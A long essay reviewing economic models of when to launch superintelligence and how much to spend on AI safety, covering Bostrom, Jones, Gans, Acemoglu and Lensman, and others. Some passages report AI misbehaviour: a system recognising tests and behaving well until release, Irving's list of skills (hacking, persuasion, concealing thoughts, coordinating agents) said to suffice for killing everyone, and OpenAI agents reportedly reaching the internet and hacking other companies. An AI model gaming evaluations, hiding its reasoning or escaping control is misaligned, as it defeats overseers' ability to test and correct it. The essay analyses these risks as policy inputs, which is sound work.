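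So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as good as one of 40. Few people value extra years this way, and most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom raises the number of years, after adjusting for quality and discounting, to the power of 0.74, a figure based on estimates from health economics. Doubling someone's years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify the coin toss. This raises the best wait in the example from 5.6 years to about 6.5 and lowers the launch risk to 12%. In the first model without discounting, it lowers the 97% limit to about 93%.

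The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a seven-year wait, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose from a failed launch. A healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. Bostrom concludes that policymakers who give priority to the worst-off should prefer an earlier launch. This assumes that the poor and the sick would receive the new treatments reasonably soon.

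The best launch date also depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim to protection, and the best launch date would be much later. He rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it can't show how much anyone would value a second or a tenth century.

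### Moving quickly, then pausing

The models so far treat superintelligence as ready to launch today. Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody has yet built a sufficiently capable system, so safety researchers can study only weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers hold it back from general use. Researchers can then examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects safety progress in this second phase to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, about the same as in the first phase for several years, and very slow after that.

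Under these assumptions, the best pause in the second phase usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If a planner could also control the length of the first phase, shortening it would often be best, because people are dying in the meantime and a year of safety work achieves more once the system exists. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Under the launch rule, the pause is short because it ends once researchers run out of quick improvements, even if the system is still dangerous. When the risk falls by 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 9.8%. When it falls by only 5% a year, that point comes at 32%. A planner should therefore hold back a system with a 15% risk while researchers are making rapid progress, and launch the same system once progress slows.

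Hurrying through the first phase helps only if the burst of safety progress comes and developers pause to use it. Bostrom points out that a leading developer can pause only until its rivals catch up, and that any lead today is only months long. If competition prevents the pause, or if a system more capable than its examiners is harder to study, hurrying only brings forward a more dangerous launch. He also warns that a badly designed or permanent pause could do more harm than good.

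The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, and a higher death rate would favour a shorter pause. Medical breakthroughs could favour a longer one by lowering the death rate, but Bostrom expects this effect to take longer because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world.

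### Letting tests decide the date

In practice, nobody would know the risk exactly, but safety tests could provide evidence about it. Bostrom models this by supposing that, when the system is first built, launching it is equally likely to have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of killing everyone. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. The probability that a system fails the test equals its risk, so a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing.

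The seven starting values average 50%, and the initial improvement lowers the average risk to 40% by the first test. A pass makes the safer possibilities more likely and lowers the estimate to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. One such test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since the system would pass 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. But a series of tests can identify the worst systems, because they keep failing.

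The planner therefore compares the value of launching with the value of more work and testing after each result, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. A system that keeps passing its tests launches earlier than it would under a fixed pause, and one that keeps failing launches later. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the expected delay is short but greater than zero.

These results assume that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The assumption does not hold if a system can recognise a test and behave well until its release. The planner would then see it pass repeatedly and launch a dangerous system sooner. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

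### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper written from the impersonal view. He argued that even a very long delay in technological development can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, because extinction would prevent a good future that a delay would only postpone. If that future would last a billion years, postponing it by 10 million years would lose 1% of it. The delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching that future from 50% to 51%. On this view, the deaths of people alive today are a real loss but a very small part of the total.

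Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives a timing rule that fits this perspective. It weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the background danger that accumulates while people wait. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of success equals the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. This is the earlier launch rule, with m now standing for that yearly chance of destruction.

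The best time to launch depends heavily on what m measures. If m in the first worked example is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, instead of the 2.5% of people who die each year, it is worth waiting 23 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 0.5%. If the background risk were 1% a year, the wait would be about 12 years. An impersonal view usually favours a longer delay than the person-affecting view does, because a person's yearly chance of dying is far higher than civilisation's yearly chance of ending. But it doesn't always favour a long delay, because in a very dangerous world humanity could go extinct from another cause during the wait.

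Some writers have considered much longer delays. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested in 2018 that humanity might spend 10,000 years debating what to value. Torges believes researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could shorten the debate to weeks or months. He doubts that it could, because AI can help people learn faster but can't make them change their values faster.

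The impersonal view also brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. Bostrom claimed in a 2013 paper that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The person-affecting view avoids that problem, but it attaches no value to humanity's survival beyond the lives of people who already exist.

### Consent and concern for descendants

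In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says Bostrom's 2026 paper shocked those who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström objects that the paper does not address consent. Heart patients choose surgery for themselves and risk only their own lives, but whoever launches superintelligence would choose for everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

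A majority vote wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because people who have time to wait would outvote the old and the gravely ill. It would still give the decision far more legitimacy than a company could. If most people refused, Bostrom's calculations wouldn't give anyone the right to overrule them, even if his figures for life expectancy were correct.

Häggström also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, not a survey result, but people plainly care about more than the length of their own lives. Critics of the paper pointed out that many want their children to thrive, want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they can understand.

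Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. In reply to critics, Bostrom said that governments act more as if they were serving their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is a fair description of most public spending. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any, and the models assign no value to the existence of future people.

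Even a modest concern for future people makes the best date much later. In the first worked example, waiting 15 years instead of seven and a half cuts the risk of extinction from 11% to 2.5%, but it also lowers a living person's chance of reaching the long life from 74% to 67%. Someone willing to give up about a tenth of that chance for later generations would therefore wait roughly twice as long.

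In Bostrom's models, as for Jones's planner, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Another critic pointed out that hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet the gamble is worse than that if future generations matter even slightly. Bostrom replied that killing people is morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to find the mass killing more repugnant than the gamble, but they don't make the gamble acceptable, and they depend on moral considerations that the models leave out.

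Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy, but readers are more likely to remember the surgery comparison and the advice to move quickly. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out the implications of a single position. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis but set it aside because the paper was already long, and he said he might never write it. Without that analysis, the paper shows that delay means a large loss for people alive today, but not that this loss outweighs everything else.

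Häggström wants development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the race to superintelligence to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough. Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, which he considers wholly inadequate.

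### How much depends on the medical gains

IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported a clarification from Bostrom in November that the 1,400-year figure is hypothetical, that it assumes medicine can eliminate deaths from ageing, and that no clinical evidence supports it.

The exact number of years gained affects the best time to launch much less than it affects the choice between launching now and never launching. If a successful launch gave people only 100 more years on average, the best wait in the example where risk falls 20% a year would rise from 7.3 years to 9.5, while the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97% to 60%.

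In the models, everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If each person instead had only a 10% chance of receiving the treatments and otherwise lived the usual 40 years, the highest acceptable risk in the first model would fall to 77%. Some critics also fear that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Death is the worst possible result of a launch in the models, so any chance of a fate worse than death would lower the acceptable risk further.

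As in Jones's models, the case for taking a large risk is weaker if people would live much longer anyway. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people alive today could expect to survive until then. In the example where risk falls by 20% a year, immediately cutting the death rate by 90% would lengthen the best wait from 7.3 years to about 19.

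Critics complained that the paper models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom answered that progress in anti-ageing medicine has been slow so far. He agreed that advances in anti-ageing medicine or cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best wait. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, but hardly anyone has signed up for it. AI systems well short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he sees as another reason to pause late instead of early.

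## Waiting to learn when a step cannot be undone

In Bostrom's testing model, delay is beneficial partly because the planner can act on test results. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, set out the idea for decisions about developing natural areas, and the French economist Claude Henry reached it separately in the same year. People who preserve a wild valley can still build there if they later find that they care little about it, but if they build first, they can't restore the valley if they later find that they valued it. Comparing the options using only today's average estimates leaves out the value of being able to act on better information later. Including that value strengthens the case for preservation, even for someone with no aversion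 to risk.

### A two-year example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run the national power grid. In this example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 75% chance that the system is sound and would bring a net benefit of $10 billion a year, and a 25% chance that it has a hidden flaw and would cause a net loss of $20 billion a year. The government counts gains and losses over two years, without discounting. Once engineers dismantle the old controls, they can't go back.

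Each year of use has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20, or $2.5 billion. Installing the system now is therefore worth $5 billion, installing it next year is worth $2.5 billion, and never installing it is worth nothing. On this comparison the government should install it now.

But suppose engineers will find out during the coming year whether the flaw exists. A government that waits will then install the system only if it is sound, which is worth 0.75 × 10, or $7.5 billion. Waiting gives up $2.5 billion in the first year but gains $5 billion, the option value, in the second by avoiding the flawed system. With these payoffs, waiting is best whenever the chance of a flaw is above 20%, whereas the simple comparison favours installing the system at any chance below 33%.

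The result depends on the installation being irreversible. If engineers could restore the old controls after a year, installing now would bring $2.5 billion in the first year and $7.5 billion in the second, and the government would have no reason to wait.

### Irreversible losses from delay

Precaution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein makes this point in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), noting that every loss is literally irreversible because nobody can get back lost time. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes a narrower test, under which a change is practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Human extinction meets that test, and so does the death of a patient whom an AI system would have saved had it not been delayed.

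The calculation should count those deaths against waiting. If the $10 billion benefit in the grid example stood for 1,000 lives at $10 million each, the result would be the same, because the comparison already includes the benefits lost in the first year. Option value is counted separately, and it arises because a government that waits can still install the system next year but can't remove it once it is installed. The deaths can still outweigh the option value if the delay is long or the government learns little from it.

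Delay can also remove options. As wolajacy warned, a pause might drive away investors and be hard to end. If a one-year wait has a chance k of becoming permanent, waiting is worth $7.5 billion × (1 − k), which is more than the $5 billion from installing now only if k is below one in three. This gives supporters of a pause a reason to set an expiry date, so that restarting doesn't require a new law.

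### Slow adoption across the economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), applies this reasoning to a technology that can spread through every sector of an economy. Each sector either keeps an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system.

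In one numerical example, a planner starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. The planner's estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back (one half in the example), times the present value of the lasting damage and lost output. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as the planner grows more confident. When the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

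If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes a short delay less harmful, because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies slower adoption only in sectors where a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. In other sectors, it justifies faster adoption.

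The result is also sensitive to the paper's 4% discount rate, which is barely above the faster technology's growth rate. At 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $500 if it grows by 3.8% a year, compared with $71 if it grows by 2.6%. At a 6% discount rate, the figures are $45 and $29. Applying the paper's rule at 6%, with its other numbers unchanged, gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one. Gradual adoption is still the best policy, but the more promising technology no longer has to be adopted more slowly.

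Without regulation, firms that bear only part of the damage would adopt the technology too quickly, and perhaps in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore, would correct both problems, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate could slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind is always better than no regulation.

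This argument supports keeping AI out of certain uses for a time much more than it supports halting development. In the model, a sector that hasn't adopted the technology suffers no damage from it, but keeping AI out of hospitals and power stations would not protect them from a system that escaped its developer's control.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real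 deployment. Laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials, but many of AI's effects depend on how people respond to it. Generative AI could discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or help them through personalised teaching, and a short trial may not show which effect is larger.

The table gives the expected value of each choice in the grid example, in billions of dollars, assuming that a year of testing or a year of full use would certainly reveal a flaw.

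| How people find the flaw | Can they restore the old controls? | Install now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Testing | No | 5 | 7.5 |
| Testing | Yes | 10 | 7.5 |
| Use only | No | 5 | 2.5 |
| Use only | Yes | 10 | 2.5 |

Waiting wins only in the first row. If only use reveals the flaw, a year's delay leaves the government as ignorant as before.

A partial rollout may be better than either choice. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If the same holds for the grid, and the step is irreversible, the government should convert 75% of it in the first year, which is worth $5.3 billion. Even a pessimist may want to start. At a 35% chance of a flaw, a year of use would lose money on average, but the government should still convert about 46% of the grid, because the information is worth more than the expected loss. If engineers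 could restore the old controls, a full trial would be worthwhile at any chance of a flaw up to 50%. (A wrong sign in the January 2024 version of Gans's paper would raise that limit to 100%.)

Gans also considers how to make learning by doing less dangerous. Governments can prepare for harms by investing in cybersecurity or support for workers who lose their jobs. They can also fund several AI designs, so that people have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. Military priorities shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, for example, and safer or more efficient designs lost out. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

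Bostrom expects safety researchers to make the fastest progress while developers hold back a finished system, but researchers would learn little during that pause about how the system affects schools or elections. If developers instead stopped training new models, people would still learn from using the existing ones, and some of those lessons would apply to stronger systems.

### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back. Its regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much of the harm to others the firm ignores, so it chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, which is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

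In the model, a firm that chooses to stay below the cap does society no harm, because it does so only to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and everyone else benefits from that option too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, under their assumptions, the cap is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. They add that a slower pace gives people time to make the technology safer.

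The guarantee is that the result will be at least as good as the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly, so its value is limited by what the regulator knows. If the regulator can't see danger coming, it may raise the cap when it should lower it.

### Answers that arrive too late

Gradual deployment works best when small failures come before large ones. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would cause a noticeable accident in half of limited trials, one trial without an accident lowers that chance to 11%. If it would cause one in 5% of trials, perhaps because the danger appears only at a larger scale, the same result lowers the chance only to 19%.

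Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, writes that several fundamental debates about AI's future and safety remain unresolved, and that people can't expect to settle them until it is too late to change course. In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, he predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, experience with weaker models may be a poor guide to stronger ones. A summary of Irving's essay in *Media Monitor* (2026) lists four skills that he thinks would be enough for an AI system to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He thinks concealment is already increasingly common in the most capable models. A system that was good at concealment could go through a careful rollout without revealing that it was dangerous.

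Events in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in a follow-up to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and had hacked other companies by July. People discovered a serious failure before it became a catastrophe, as supporters of gradual deployment would hope. But OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. A faster or more capable system might not have left outsiders that much time.

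Irving concludes that developers should pause now, but his argument that answers will come too late weakens one reason for pausing. A pause that won't settle the debates has little option value. In the first row of the grid table, waiting a year and learning nothing would be worth $2.5 billion instead of $7.5 billion, and the government should install the system at once. Irving's case for a pause therefore relies mainly on his estimate of the danger, about 50%. If the grid system had a 50% chance of a flaw, it would lose $5 billion a year on average, and the government should refuse to install it until someone improved those odds. People who think the danger is 1% could agree with Irving that the answers will come too late and still oppose a pause.

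Governments can also keep options open without delaying AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should now build the capacity to regulate it, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. This would help a government that later decided to intervene, and it would cost relatively little if the danger proved small. But evidence about the danger would not arrive sooner unless the government also used that capacity to look for it.

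## How much to spend on making AI safer

A middle course between halting AI and proceeding unchanged is to build it and pay to reduce the danger. Jones's earlier models did not include this option. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and calculates what share of its income a society should spend on making extinction less likely.

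### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity enough to lower GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

This is suggestive at best, as Jones admits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%. People also had good reason to think that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI.

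If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how much the spending reduces the risk.

### Jones's formula

The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

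Here δ is the risk of extinction and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets δ at 1% and v at 180, since he values a remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times average annual US consumption of $56,000. If η is only 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

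The full model represents the effectiveness of spending as a curve because it changes as spending grows. In the baseline, the risk over ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and each further year's GDP would halve the remainder of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this figure changes when one assumption changes.

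| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
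| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending is more effective, the best amount to spend can be lower, because society needs less money to get the same result. Only the last row includes people not yet born.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of that removable share. Jones also varied the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

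Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's formula, the first dollar in the baseline buys about $4 worth. If the risk, the share of it that spending can remove, or the effectiveness of spending is only a fifth as large, that figure falls below $1 and society should spend nothing. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the share of cases with zero optimal spending fell to 13%, and average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

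### A mismatch of units

These percentages are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In return, each person's chance of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The error arises because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's income. With a ten-year period, this overstates the value of safety tenfold. The March 2025 draft contains the mismatch, and the slides for Jones's talk that August repeat the draft's results.

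Once the units match, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction makes it zero in roughly 85% of the random runs. Justifying a lot of spending takes a higher risk or more effective spending than Jones assumed. If the ten-year risk were 5%, for example, the best amount in the corrected baseline would be about 8% of GDP a year.

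With η at 0.01, the short formula gives about 0.2% of GDP, or some $50 billion a year, while the full model gives zero. The results differ because the full model assumes that the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth, whereas a constant η implies that the early money does most of the good, as it would if funders chose the most promising research first. The second assumption seems more realistic for a young field, though neither comes from data. In his slides, Jones lists the effectiveness of spending as the missing piece of the argument, and suggests that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify.

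### A case that ignores future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is much more effective. They consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century and about 1.85% in the next decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

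In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if only those people were counted.

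Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of the cost-benefit analysis. If it would be an overwhelming loss for trillions of future people never to exist, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Voters would reject such policies, and Shulman and Thornley think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety while keeping public support. Governments could then add projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, as far as citizens were willing to pay for them.

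The weak point is again the estimate of how much the spending would reduce risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. They defend their figure by arguing that, in a thousand possible worlds consistent with our evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This modest-sounding claim covers the whole package, in which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Most of the money goes to biological defence, which would also help against ordinary pandemics. The AI budget is easier to defend on its own because, by the earlier break-even method, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 340,000.

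### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each precaution separately, and paying for every one that seems worth its cost, can be a mistake when the precautions are expensive. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them, and the risk aversion coefficient is 2. If society faced only one of them, it would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If the other were also going to happen, it would give up as much as 40%, because a further loss hurts people more when they already expect to be poorer.

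But society would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Once it has given up 40% to prevent the first, it values what remains more highly and would give up only a third of it to prevent the second. Suppose each precaution costs 35%. Each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet the best policy is to prevent only one of the catastrophes. A government also can't simply deal with the worst danger first and then work down the list. In an example with three catastrophes, preventing one of them has by far the largest net benefit and is the best choice if society can prevent only one, but the best policy overall is to prevent the other two instead.

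How much this matters for AI depends on what the safety programme costs. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.14% of US GDP a year, too little to noticeably change the value of a dollar, so they can judge it by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A programme costing 8% of GDP would have to compete for money with preparations for pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction also complicates the result about background risk. In Martin and Pindyck's model, catastrophes leave survivors poorer, which makes further protection more valuable. A second threat of extinction makes protection against AI less valuable, because there is less to gain from surviving AI if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

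### Spending in 2026

Toby Ord estimated that spending on reducing AI risk was between $10 million and $50 million in 2020, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In 2025, the philanthropic funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* alone gave roughly $550 million. They expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some grants appear twice.

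Developers also pay for safety work, mostly without publishing the amounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a partial figure. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's total spending on computing at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter. If the July week was typical, computing for safety work cost the company at most $2.4 billion a year, not counting salaries.

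These sums total about $4 billion, or 0.015% of US GDP. Spending by other developers and governments would raise that figure, but it would probably remain far below the $50 billion from the corrected short formula.

### Whether money is what's missing

More money helps only if people can turn it into safety. Grantmakers are scarce. The *Bulletin* lists two staff at the OpenAI Foundation for an expected $250 million of safety grants in 2026. People in the field also disagree about what to fund. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complains that jobs and grants reward unambitious safety research. One commenter replies that the ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer the inner workings of models was probably bad for the field because it occupied people who could have done more useful work. If insiders can't agree on whether a major programme helped, funders will struggle to spend ten times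 as much well, and although they can pay to train more researchers, that takes years.

For developers, computing power is scarcer than cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, but a chip used for safety research can't also serve customers or build better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a hypothetical developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and reaches AI better than the top human experts in 18 months. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the chance of losing control from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service.

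That return is very high, but Gan based the scenario on other people's judgements about risk and doesn't present the results as estimates of real probabilities. The comparison between spending more and slowing down is more informative. In Gan's main case, adding a slowdown in capability research to the spending improves the result by less than one percentage point. Slowing down becomes more attractive if much safety progress comes from thought and experience that extra chips can't speed up. Amodei believes that investing in prevention is no longer enough, and that developers also need to slow down so that prevention can keep up.

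Competition makes it harder for developers to spend more on safety. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders' view that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A developer that moves a third of its research budget to safety, as Bengio and others proposed in 2024, bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax wouldn't put one domestic company at a disadvantage to another, but it couldn't by itself bind foreign rivals.

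A chip tax would also give safety research income that doesn't depend on donors who got rich from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A crash in AI companies' value would shrink that sum. One contributor to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) suggests this loss may be fine, since safety funding would be much less valuable if AI slowed down. The tax would have some of the same weakness, because its revenue would fall whenever developers bought fewer chips.

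## The insurance argument from climate economics

Climate economists have long faced a question like Jones's: how much to give up now to reduce a danger they can't measure well. For years, most of them used an approach Nordhaus pioneered, comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from the most likely amount of warming. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) recalls that such studies usually recommended modest cuts at first and tighter limits in later decades.

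The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, called for deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Critics attacked its low discount rate, but Dietz (2014), in *Climate change mitigation as catastrophic risk management*, points out that Stern had also replaced the single best guess with many possible outcomes, some of them very bad. That change raised the estimated cost of unchecked warming from 0.6% to 1.1% of world GDP at a high discount rate, and from 3.5% to 10.9% at a low one.

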